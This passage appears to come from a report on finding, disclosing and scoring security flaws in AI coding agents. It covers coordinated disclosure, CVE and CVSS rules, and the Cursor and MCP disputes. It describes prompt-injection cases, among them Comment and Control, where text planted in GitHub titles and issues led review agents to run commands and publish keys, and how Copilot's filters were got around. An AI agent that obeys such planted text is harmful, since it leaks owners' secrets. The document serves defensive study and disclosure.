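Scanning an agent's code without running it can't show whether an attacker could reach a flagged line. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing each suspected flaw on the running agent. The system first maps where outside text can enter the agent, which functions call which, and which operations could do damage. To this map it adds known types of weakness from public databases, suspicious code that an AI model finds in the source, and the agent's own defences. It then traces routes from entry points to dangerous operations. For each route, a model writes a test conversation of up to five turns, and the system runs it to see whether a security violation occurs. Experts then review the results.

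AgentLens traced 70 routes and confirmed 44 flaws in five open-source coding agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code), taking about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the flaws now have CVE identifiers. One of them is in Aider's function for fetching web pages, which did not check whether an address belonged to a private network. A misled agent could request internal data if the user approved the fetch.

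Nobody knows how many flaws those five agents contain, so the 44 can't be turned into a detection rate. To measure one, Lv and colleagues tested AgentLens on 20 publicly known flaws in OpenClaw. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that AgentLens uses, was also tested on its own three times. It found none of the flaws in one attempt and two in each of the others. The model's training data may have included descriptions of these flaws, but its low scores on its own suggest that memorization doesn't explain the 15 that AgentLens found. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the gap between AgentLens and a model working alone may now be smaller.

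Lv and colleagues also compared AgentLens with Agent Audit and with AgentFuzz, which automatically varies single prompts to find one that reaches dangerous code.

| Agent tested | AgentLens | Agent Audit | AgentFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 flaws | 0 | 3 |
| Aider | 8 flaws | 3 | 0 |

Agent Audit found 95% of the flaws in its makers' own test and none in Langflow, where some of its alarms were about dummy keys in test files. As in the earlier comparison, the researchers had built the winning tool, which weakens the result. Still, the gap between Agent Audit's two results is a good reason to distrust a detection rate from short samples when choosing a tool for a whole product.

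AgentLens gave fairly stable results. Five repeated runs on Aider each confirmed seven or eight flaws, and a run with a different model, GLM-5.2, confirmed seven. A company that makes agents could sensibly run a fast scanner on every change and a system like AgentLens before each release. The company would still need experts to check the results and to look for flaws in categories the software doesn't cover.

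### From a private report to publication

Someone who finds a flaw in another company's product has to decide whom to tell and when. In coordinated disclosure, the process usually runs as follows:

1. The finder looks up the supplier's security contact, often in a file called security.txt on its website, and sends a private report.
2. The supplier confirms that it has the report and tries to reproduce the flaw.
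3. The two sides discuss how serious the flaw is and agree on a date for publication.
4. The supplier writes and tests a fix, and checks whether its other products have the same flaw.
5. The supplier releases the fix with an advisory, usually with a CVE identifier. The finder publishes the technical details at the same time or a little later.

If the supplier doesn't reply, or the flaw affects several suppliers, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

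Two international standards describe the supplier's role in handling vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports from outsiders and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the supplier's internal work, from checking a report to releasing a fix. Neither standard sets a deadline for the fix.

Security researchers have argued for decades about when to publish the flaws they find. Those who favour immediate publication, known as full disclosure, say that criminals may already know about a flaw, that users can't protect themselves from one they haven't heard of, and that suppliers neglect problems that aren't public. Their opponents reply that publishing a flaw before users have a fix to install gives a working attack to people who would never have found it.

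A deadline is a compromise between these positions. The finder keeps quiet for a fixed period, then publishes whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known period. If the supplier releases a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing details, to give users time to install the fix. The CERT Coordination Center's usual period is 45 days. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 analysis by Arora and colleagues as evidence that disclosure greatly speeds up the release of patches.

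### What a report on an agent has to contain

If a sentence in issue 214 leads the shop's agent to read a file of keys, up to four parties may have something to fix.

| What went wrong | Who can repair it |
|---|---|
| The model treated a stranger's sentence as part of its task | The model's developer |
| The harness ran a call that a rule denied | The harness maker |
| An MCP server returned a file from outside the project | The tool's supplier |
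| The agent had access to keys that it didn't need | The deployer, here the shop's developer |

The finder often can't tell which of these applies, because the model and the service around it may run on a company's servers, where the company can change the version without notice. A flaw that worked on Monday may fail on Friday because the company fixed it or changed the model, or just by chance. Longpre and colleagues report that AI developers need to know the model, its version, where the user was and how the user reached it. Claude, for example, is available on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products, such as Cursor. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name.

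The table shows how a good report might describe a flaw in an invented coding agent called Tern.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Tern 4.2.1 on macOS |
| Model and access | The model's full version name, used through a Tern subscription |
| Settings | Every call needs approval except file reads; one rule denies reads outside the project; no MCP servers; sandbox off |
| Flaw | Tern's attachment viewer opens files that the rule should block |
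| Likely cause | Tern checks file paths in its file-reading tool but not in the viewer |
| Possible attacker | Anyone who can write an issue in a public project |
| Model's behaviour | In 40 new sessions, the model requested the forbidden file 6 times (15%) |
| Harness's behaviour | Tern opened the file all 6 times, and in 10 of 10 direct tests without the model |
| Effect | A fake password entered the model's input; no real data left the machine |
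| Evidence | Session numbers, times, Tern's log and a private copy of the test project |
| Suggested fix | Apply the same path check to every tool that opens files |
| Others informed | The model's developer, on the same day |
| Publication | Planned for 90 days after this report, or earlier by agreement |

The report gives two success rates because the two faults need different repairs. The harness fails every time, so Tern's maker can reproduce that fault without a model and fix it with ordinary code. The model's 15% rate is for its developer to reduce. If the report gave only the combined figure, Tern's maker might mistake the problem for an occasional model error.

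The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. Six successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 29% (95% confidence interval). If the true rate is 15%, three independent attempts will all fail 61% of the time, so a supplier who tries the attack only three times may close a valid report. Something similar happened to Pillar's report on Codex, which the first reviewers couldn't reproduce because the model refused. The same calculation applies to testing a fix. Ten failed attacks are weak evidence of a repair, since ten attacks on an unchanged flaw would all fail about 20% of the time. Forty would all fail only about 0.2% of the time.

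### Where to send it

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, using versions from July 2025 to January 2026. OpenAI's security form had the fewest fields, with 7, and MITRE's had the most, with 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Only Google's form and the CERT Coordination Center's asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what to handle first.

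Many companies also pay for reports through a bug bounty, whose scope defines which flaws qualify. Some use an outside platform, such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, to receive and check the reports.

| Company | Main route for security flaws | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | HackerOne form, which allows anonymity | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems; a separate bounty for model safety was open by invitation only |
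| Google | Its own reward programme for AI products | Three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines; harmful content goes to other channels |
| OpenAI | Bugcrowd form | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems; harmful content goes to a second form |

Microsoft also runs a bounty for AI products, but the comparison did not include it. Companies revise their scopes often, so a finder should read the current terms before testing.

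These boundaries suit a flaw with one clear owner. The finder of the Tern flaw could easily report the harness fault to Tern's maker. But a model developer might treat the 15% as a question of model behaviour and direct the report to another channel, or reject it as out of scope.

A flaw may also affect many suppliers at once. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) covers eight related flaws in seven coding agents, four of which had no patch when the details came out. The first supplier to publish a fix can reveal the flaw in other suppliers' products. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, so the finder usually has to fill in a separate form for each company.

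Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to remove that work. The finder answers a few questions about the kind of flaw, completes at least six fields and can then send one machine-readable report to several developers, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw, including those that involve no malicious actor, an approach that draws on the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Several organisations, including some that helped to design the system, have agreed to connect to it. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

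### Legal protection for people who test

Testing someone else's system can break computer-crime law or the company's terms of use. A safe harbour is a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who exposed flaws. Companies already had bounties and protections for conventional security research, but these did not cover AI safety research.

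In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who studies why a model gives dangerous advice, for instance, may not be looking for a security flaw in the usual sense.

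HackerOne (2026) published a voluntary safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith research as authorised, take no legal action, waive some restrictive terms of use and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. HackerOne's general safe harbour excludes research done for extortion.

The AI version applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which is a serious limit for agents. A test of the shop's agent could involve Anthropic's model, GitHub's service and a third company's MCP server. If only Anthropic had adopted the safe harbour, the tester would have no such promise from the other two. It is also hard to tell which companies have adopted it. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but doesn't name any company that had adopted the new terms.

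Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, asks researchers to do no more than they need to prove a flaw and to avoid copying or deleting data. It supports their right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company, which is reasonable if the company answers their messages.

### Seven months of waiting at Cursor

In December 2025 the security company Mindgard found a flaw in the Windows version of Cursor. When a user opened a project, Cursor looked for the program Git in several places, including the project's own folder. If an attacker had put a malicious program with Git's file name there, Cursor ran it with the user's permissions and without warning. The attack didn't involve an AI model. Mindgard demonstrated it with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* gives most of the dates below.

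| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard reports the flaw to Cursor's security address |
| 15 January 2026 | Cursor's security chief explains that an automatic invitation to its private bounty had failed; Mindgard resubmits through HackerOne |
| 16 January | Mindgard learns that the report is closed as out of scope and objects; HackerOne reproduces the flaw and reopens the report |
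| 20 January | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the details |
| 16 February to 1 April | Mindgard requests news four times and gets no reply from Cursor |
| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes the full details |
| 15 July | Cursor responds on its public forum |
| August | Cursor announces a fix and tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later |

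Cursor argued in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* that the flaw was outside its bounty program because customers are responsible for the projects they open. It also admitted that it had not replied to Mindgard promptly. Mindgard responded in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that a company may decide which reports earn a reward, but that this decision doesn't determine whether customers need a fix. Cursor later decided to change the software, which supports Mindgard's point.

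The flaw may already have been patched when Mindgard published. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, reports that Cursor had fixed it shortly before. A customer's forum post, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, cites press reports in which a Cursor spokesperson gave the date as 13 July. But Cursor's statement of 15 July did not mention a fix. The Hacker News (2026) established that Mindgard had last tested the flaw on 30 April, in version 3.2.16, although version 3.11 had come out on 10 July. Mindgard could have avoided this doubt by testing the current version just before publishing.

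A 90-day deadline would have expired on 15 March if counted from the first email, or on 20 April if counted from the day HackerOne confirmed delivery. Users would have learned of the danger about three or four months earlier. Even without a patch, they could have opened unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine or blocked programs in project folders from running.

Cursor also seems to have been able to meet such a deadline. In February, while Mindgard was waiting, Cursor published an advisory for another flaw involving Git, which Novee had reported and Cursor had fixed. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a further flaw that Cursor fixed in three days.

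Secrecy gave users little protection by then. In June the company Cymulate published an account of the same kind of weakness in several AI coding tools, and Git's password manager for Windows had needed a fix for a similar flaw in 2020. An attacker who read about either flaw could have tried the idea on Cursor.

On the other side, Mindgard's article described a very simple attack when users had no official word of a fix. The CVE record, VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), includes a 17 July assessment in which CISA noted a public demonstration but no known attacks. Publication also disrupted work for the customer who wrote on the forum, whose security team had stopped colleagues from using Cursor because it could find no official statement that the flaw was fixed. Cursor later confirmed in the same thread that it had changed how the software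 finds Git.

Publication doesn't guarantee a repair either. When Cymulate published on 4 June, GitHub, Google and OpenAI had not released fixes for the similar flaws it had reported to them. If Cursor fixed its flaw on 13 July, it did so six weeks after Mindgard announced that it intended to publish and one day before Mindgard published. That timing suggests that the prospect of publication helped, but Cursor hasn't explained the timing.

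On balance, the case supports setting a deadline in the first report. Mindgard's published timeline shows no planned disclosure date until June, so Cursor could ignore the messages for more than five months without knowing when that would have consequences. The failed invitation in December is a reason to count the days from confirmed delivery, as long as a supplier can't avoid the deadline by never confirming receipt.

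### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

A finder's deadline has no legal force, but European law now sets some deadlines for suppliers. The EU Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Under its text, reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 for active exploitation of a vulnerability in a product and for severe incidents that affect a product's security.

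A manufacturer that learns of active exploitation has to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer also has to inform affected users. These duties also cover products already on the market.

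The Act doesn't have a separate category for agents, so its coverage depends on how a company supplies each one.

| Agent | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A commercial coding agent that customers install | Covered |
| The maker's own online service, if the installed agent can't perform one of its functions without it | Covered as part of the product |
| An agent that customers use only through a website | Generally not covered as a product, though other EU rules may apply |
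| A free open-source agent with no commercial activity behind it | Not covered; organisations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties |
| An agent that a company builds for its own staff | Not covered, because the company doesn't put it on the market |

The second row may be hard to apply. A coding agent cannot work without a model, but the model may come from a different company than the harness. Under the Act, a remote service counts as part of a product only if it was designed by the manufacturer or under the manufacturer's responsibility.

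The reporting duties would not have ended Mindgard's wait, even if they had applied in December 2025. They require reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited a flaw, and Mindgard had only a demonstration. The Act's broader requirements, which apply from 11 December 2027, are more relevant to that case. Manufacturers will have to repair vulnerabilities without delay, provide a contact address for reports and have a policy on coordinated disclosure. Because "without delay" does not specify a number of days, finders will still have a reason to set their own deadlines.

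## What counts as a vulnerability, and how severe it is

A supplier that accepts a report has to decide whether the flaw gets a CVE identifier and how severe it is. Scanners use the identifier to find affected versions, and many companies use the severity score to decide which updates to install first. Both decisions are harder for flaws in agents than for flaws in most other software, because the harm may depend on what a model does and how much access the user has granted it.

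### How a flaw gets a CVE

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that may assign CVE identifiers. Many CNAs are suppliers that cover their own products, while others are researchers, bounty platforms or national response teams. All of them follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. The rules define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

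A CNA should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, expects the vulnerability to become public and covers the product. It should do so even if no fix exists. It must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as AI. If it still can't decide after an honest effort, it should assign an identifier.

A supplier that is a CNA usually gets the first chance to assign an identifier to a flaw in its product. Once the flaw is public, the supplier has 72 hours to do so. If it refuses or doesn't reply, a supervising organisation called a Root has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the identifier. The supplier has more control before the flaw is public, because a finder who is told that no vulnerability exists has to open a formal dispute.

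### A coding error, a default and a gullible model

Tern, the invented coding agent from the sample report, has a viewer that opens files its user's rules deny. This clearly counts as a vulnerability because the rule is an explicit security policy and the viewer violates it every time. The model requested the forbidden file in only 15% of sessions, but that doesn't change the classification, because the viewer would open the file whatever led to the request.

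Suppose instead that the viewer works, but a new installation of Tern lets the agent run any command without approval. CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it is surprising, poorly documented or directly exploitable. They may decline to do so if the setting is consistently well documented and widely known. If Tern requires approval by default and the shop's developer switches that off, that isn't a vulnerability in Tern. According to the rules, decisions about defaults are disputed more than most. If a supplier changes a default to fix a vulnerability, as Google did for unattended runs of Gemini CLI, other CNAs should accept the supplier's judgement, which settles some of these disputes.

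Now suppose Tern has safe defaults and no coding error, but its model follows a planted instruction in 2 of every 100 sessions. The rules advise against counting a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. They don't mention a model's trained resistance to planted instructions, but it seems to be a technique of this kind. Otherwise, every new wording that worked could need its own identifier, and no single release would fix them all.

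Misleading a model counts as a vulnerability if the model can then do something the product was supposed to prevent. EchoLeak received a CVE, and Microsoft could fix the ways Copilot leaked data without making its model immune to planted text. Zafran's *No CVE, no problem* reports that the CVE Program's AI working group, formed in August 2024, reached a similar early conclusion that prompt injection can qualify if it exposes personal data but generally doesn't if it only evades detection.

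### Applications, models and CWE-1427

In October 2025 the working group presented a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should receive CVEs. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), the draft covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads saved models. The group thought that flaws come mostly from the applications built on AI models rather than from the models themselves.

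This position fits how CVEs work. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) explains that CVE identifiers are most closely associated with products, while other catalogues describe broader categories of weakness. An application such as Tern has a version number and a supplier who can release a fix, whereas a weakness common to all language models has no single owner and no patched version to install.

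Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, measured how many CVE records concern AI. A system of AI agents, in which one proposes a label and another criticises it, sorted about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57%, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain accounted for 1.05% of all records (about 1,340), and attacks aimed at AI systems' own behaviour for 0.52% (about 670). Maugeri matched the second group to NIST's classification of attacks and found some categories underrepresented.

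The two-to-one ratio is consistent with the working group's position but can't confirm it. CVE records contain only flaws that someone reported and a CNA accepted, so if CNAs reject flaws in models, the records will contain few of them however common they are. The smaller count is also sensitive to labelling errors. If the system had mislabelled one in 200 of the records unrelated to AI as attacks on AI, it would have added about 630 false entries to that count.

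A CVE identifies one flaw, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies kinds of flaw. Its category for prompt injection is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. A product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' text from the developer's directions. The CWE lists it as a subtype of command injection.

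CWE-1427 fits agents less well than its name suggests. According to its guidance, a different category may be needed when a prompt includes third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". By early December 2026, 32 CVE records cited CWE-1427. One of them describes a program in IBM's operating system IBM i that calls a library unsafely and has no apparent connection with language models. MITRE's record for the hotel-search flaw in Semantic Kernel lists it under code injection instead, even though planted text could trigger it. The number of records under CWE-1427 therefore doesn't show how many flaws involve prompt injection.

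### Comment and Control

In October 2025 the security engineer Aonan Guan found that a stranger could steal keys from Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for checking proposed changes on GitHub. The tool pasted the title of a proposed change into the model's prompt, so instructions in a title could lead the agent to run commands and publish the project's keys as a "security finding". Guan then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University to confirm similar attacks on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. He called the pattern "Comment and Control" because GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen keys.

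The Gemini attack used text that posed as a trusted part of the prompt, and the agent posted its own key in a public comment. Copilot was harder to attack. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, describes three protections that GitHub had added outside the model, and a gap in each:

- A filter removed secrets from the process that ran commands, but that process could still read them from others.
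- A scanner looked for keys only in their usual format.
- A firewall restricted outgoing traffic but had to allow GitHub, where the attacker could collect the result.

The Copilot attack also needed a person to assign the malicious issue to the agent, though the instructions were invisible on the page. The other two attacks could start automatically. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from runs started by a change submitted from an outsider's copy of a project, so attacking Anthropic's tool this way worked only if the project's owner had loosened that rule.

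BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* gives the dates of the reports and payments.

| Product | Reported | Bounty | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | 17 October 2025 | $100, on 25 November | Blocked one command and updated its documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | 29 October 2025 | $1,337, on 20 January 2026 | Added protective instructions to the prompt |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | 8 February 2026 | $500, on 4 March | Called the flaw an architectural limitation and explored further restrictions |

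Anthropic asked Guan whether the attack could expose keys as well as run commands. After he showed that it could, the company raised the attack's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, in the critical range. Anthropic also said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In its updated documentation, it advised owners to use the tool only on trusted changes and to require approval before it ran on outsiders' work.

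GitHub first closed the report it received, saying that the issue was known and that it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of leak, and GitHub reopened the report. BestHub lists a fix on 4 March, but in the reply Guan quotes, GitHub said only that it was "actively exploring" further restrictions. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* adds that GitHub's security roadmap, published that month, included a firewall for outgoing traffic and tighter limits on which runs receive secrets.

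When Guan published his account on 15 April 2026, none of the three companies had assigned a CVE or issued an advisory, according to Lyons (2026) in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*. Guan told Lyons he knew that some users had pinned their projects to a vulnerable version. Those users wouldn't receive a fix automatically, and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that, without a CVE, scanners wouldn't flag the old version either.

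The companies' best defence is that no patch could make these agents immune to planted text. Guan himself writes that the injection "is not a bug" but part of the context that an agent has to read. Anthropic can add that its documentation rules out untrusted changes. This has some support from the CVE Program, which advises CNAs that use AI to look for flaws not to assign a CVE when untrusted input can reach a product only in an unsupported installation.

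The argument for CVEs is stronger, at least for Anthropic and GitHub. Anthropic had rated the flaw critical and changed its software, and owners had to act to protect themselves. A warning in the documentation doesn't reach someone who set up the tool months earlier. GitHub's filter was evidence of a security policy, which the attack violated. Under today's rules, a CNA should publish a vulnerability and assign it an identifier when people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. This version of the rules came later, but users needed a warning just as much in April.

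The repairs were also narrow. In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said that Google's agent still had the same tools and that Anthropic had blocked one command instead of limiting its agent to the commands a reviewer needs. He had not attempted a full attack on Anthropic's repaired version. Anthropic did assign a CVE to one of the flaws that Meged later presented at Black Hat, so a flaw in a pipeline agent can qualify as a vulnerability.

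### A flaw or a feature in MCP

A harness starts a local MCP server by running a command stored in its settings. The official MCP libraries run whatever command they receive. In April 2026 the company OX Security argued that this design is itself a vulnerability. If a product lets an outsider influence the command, the outsider can run any program on the machine, and the library reports an error only after the program has run.

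OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that its researchers ran commands on six live platforms. It also lists ten affected products with CVEs, although two of them share an identifier, apparently by mistake. One of the ten is the coding tool Windsurf, where planted text could lead the agent to add a malicious server to its own settings. OX calls this attack "zero-click", but its technical account begins with the victim copying a prompt from the attacker's website.

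OX's headline figures of more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers are also less precise than they look. A download doesn't show that anyone exposed the command setting to strangers, and the 200,000 is an estimate. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers.

OX contacted Anthropic, which created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), on 7 January. Anthropic replied that running the command was an explicit part of the design, which it believed to be "a secure default". It left developers responsible for checking any input that reaches the command. The strongest argument for this view is that the function exists to start programs. The MCP project's security policy similarly states that malicious servers already have "arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The policy does treat injection bugs in the official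 libraries as vulnerabilities, but warns that the local connection is not a sandbox.

OX's best argument is that a safer library would protect thousands of products, while Anthropic's approach relies on every developer to avoid the same mistake. The developers of Flowise, a tool for building agents, knew about the danger and restricted which commands users could enter, but OX got past the check by using an option of a permitted command. OX proposed that the libraries accept only commands on a pre-approved list, or require developers to switch on arbitrary commands with a setting whose name includes the word "unsafe".

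Under the CVE rules, when products are vulnerable because of a shared specification, each product gets its own CVE if there is a secure way to use the specification, and the specification gets a single CVE if there isn't. OX's own example of intended use, in which the developer hard-codes the command, is safe from outsiders who can only supply input. Separate CVEs for the affected products were therefore the right outcome, and Anthropic has the better case on classification.

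That doesn't settle whether the design is good. Cantina's *MCP stdio code execution risk* notes that MCP's own guidance treats setting up a local server as a code-execution risk that requires explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing. OX's "unsafe" setting would put that warning where developers and reviewers would see it. It wouldn't have protected Flowise, which would probably have switched the setting on and relied on its own check. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) supports changing the protocol's design as well as individual products, but because of how agents choose tools, trust each other's output and share context, not because of this command setting.

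### Scoring one flaw under two sets of permissions

CVSS turns a description of a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. The base score in version 3.1 combines how easily someone can exploit the flaw with how much harm follows. It doesn't estimate how likely an attack is or how many people use the product. When the harm stays within the security boundary of the flawed product, the formulas are

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times [1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]$$

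$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. The other four values describe where the attacker can attack from, how complex the attack is, which privileges it needs and whether it requires action by a user. If there is any impact, the score is the sum of the two results, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

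Suppose Tern also has a check that parses some commands incorrectly, so Tern runs them despite a rule that denies them. An attacker can write such a command in a public issue, but a user has to ask Tern to work on the issue. The attack comes over a network (0.85), has low complexity (0.77), needs no privileges (0.85) and requires a user's action (0.62), so exploitability is 2.84. The impact depends on what Tern's commands can access.

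| | Tern runs with the developer's full rights | Tern runs in a disposable copy without keys or network access |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Read, change or delete anything the developer can | Put some private project text into the proposed change, or make a limited harmful edit |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | High, high, high | Low, low, none |
| Impact | 5.87 | 2.51 |
| Base score | 8.8 (high) | 5.4 (medium) |

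The faulty code is identical in both columns. Tern's maker would normally publish one base score for a reasonable worst case, which is 8.8 if people commonly run Tern with full rights. CVSS's environmental metrics let a customer recalculate the score for its own installation. A team that runs Tern in disposable copies could use these metrics to justify a lower priority, as long as it is sure that every copy has those limits.

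### Google's lower rating of two reports

Suppliers also use their own scales to decide rewards and priorities. Google gave Pillar's two Antigravity reports a lower rating because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. Cohen and colleagues quote its reply to the report about the sandbox profile, which explains that an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing planted instructions. Google also praised the "exceptional quality" of both reports.

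Google has a reasonable case for considering how hard a flaw is to exploit, since a team with limited time should first fix what attackers can use most easily. But Cohen and colleagues point out that coding agents routinely read documentation, issues and outside packages, so planted instructions can reach an agent without the user doing anything unusual. Google's argument is stronger for the sandbox profile, which was exposed only if the user had turned off Secure Mode, than for the editor tasks, which could be used to bypass that mode.

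CVSS gives only modest weight to this kind of difficulty. If Tern's flaw needed no action by the user, its score with full rights would be 9.8 instead of 8.8. A supplier's internal downgrade can have a larger effect, because customers may see neither a score nor a fix. Pillar lists no CVE for either Antigravity finding.

### Success rates and proposals for a better score

CVSS has no field for how often an attack succeeds. The closest one in version 3.1 is attack complexity, which is either low or high. Changing it to high would lower Tern's score with full rights from 8.8 to 7.5, whether the attack worked half the time or once in a thousand attempts.

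Version 4.0 adds a field called attack requirements, for attacks that depend on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control, including attacks that may need several attempts. Amazon's record for CVE-2026-136267, reproduced on the Common Weakness Enumeration page, shows how this can affect a score. The flaw let an attacker run commands in a customer's online workspace in Kiro Web if the agent repeated specially written content. It affected agents running certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon scored it 8.8 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 4.0, where it marked attack requirements as present. Amazon doesn't explain that choice, but a likely reason is that the flaw depended on particular models.

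The new field still has only two settings, so an attack that succeeds 15% of the time could receive the same score as one that succeeds 0.2% of the time. Over 20 independent attempts, the first has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, and the second about 4%. A base score is supposed to describe properties that don't change over time or between installations, but a success rate changes when a supplier replaces the model, even if the agent's version number stays the same. A base score that included a success rate could therefore soon be wrong.

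*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes separate "AI-CVE" identifiers with their own severity score. In its example, a flaw scores 9.0 because the flaw exposes confidential information, is of medium exploitability and affects a broad range of applications. CVSS already covers the first two factors but not the third. "Medium exploitability" is no more informative about an attack's success rate than CVSS's "low complexity". A separate scale would also make it harder for a company to decide whether to repair its agent or its web server first. Many agent flaws, such as Tern's misread commands, are ordinary software errors.

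Extra information alongside the score would be more useful. CISA already adds three such fields to many CVE records. For the Kiro flaw, it recorded that there was no known exploitation, that the attack couldn't be automated, and that the technical impact was total. CVSS 4.0 also has optional fields that don't change the score, such as automation and recovery, but Amazon left them undefined. For an agent, a record could add the exact model, the permissions assumed, and the number of attempts and successes. The shop's developer could then see whether a score of 8.8 was calculated for an agent with access to a folder of keys, and recalculate it for an agent without that access.

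## Fixing flaws and telling users

After a supplier accepts a report, it must decide how to remove the danger, and users may have to act before the fix protects them. The supplier of an agent can change the code, choose a safer default, add a filter, use a better model, or publish a warning.

| Fix | Who has to act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code | The supplier writes it; users of installed software install it | Users stay on the old version |
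| Safer default | The supplier changes it; users install the update and review any settings they saved earlier | The change breaks existing work, so owners switch it back |
| New filter or model | Whoever runs the filter or model; users who pinned an old model have to switch | An attacker finds wording that still works |
| Written warning | Every user has to read it and change what they do | People who set up the product earlier never see it |

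A code change works well for a flaw with a definite cause. Tern, the invented coding agent, has a viewer that opens files its user's rules deny, because it doesn't check the file path. If Tern's maker adds that check, this fixes every updated copy, whatever the model outputs.

A safer default protects people who never change their settings. It can also break pipelines that relied on the old behaviour. Google's change to unattended runs of Gemini CLI could have this effect. A pipeline's owner, in a hurry to fix it, may restore the unsafe setting and forget about it.

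A filter or a better model lowers an attack's success rate but leaves the agent with the same powers. These defenses may be the only option when no rule can separate harmful actions from those the job requires, as with a bad edit to the shop's `ratings.py`, but they are a poor substitute for a rule that can. According to Aonan Guan, Google took this approach when it added protective instructions to its pipeline agent's prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged.

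A warning takes the least work for the supplier and the most for users. It makes sense when the risky function is the purpose of the product, or when users need a workaround while they wait for a patch.

### Hosted services and installed software

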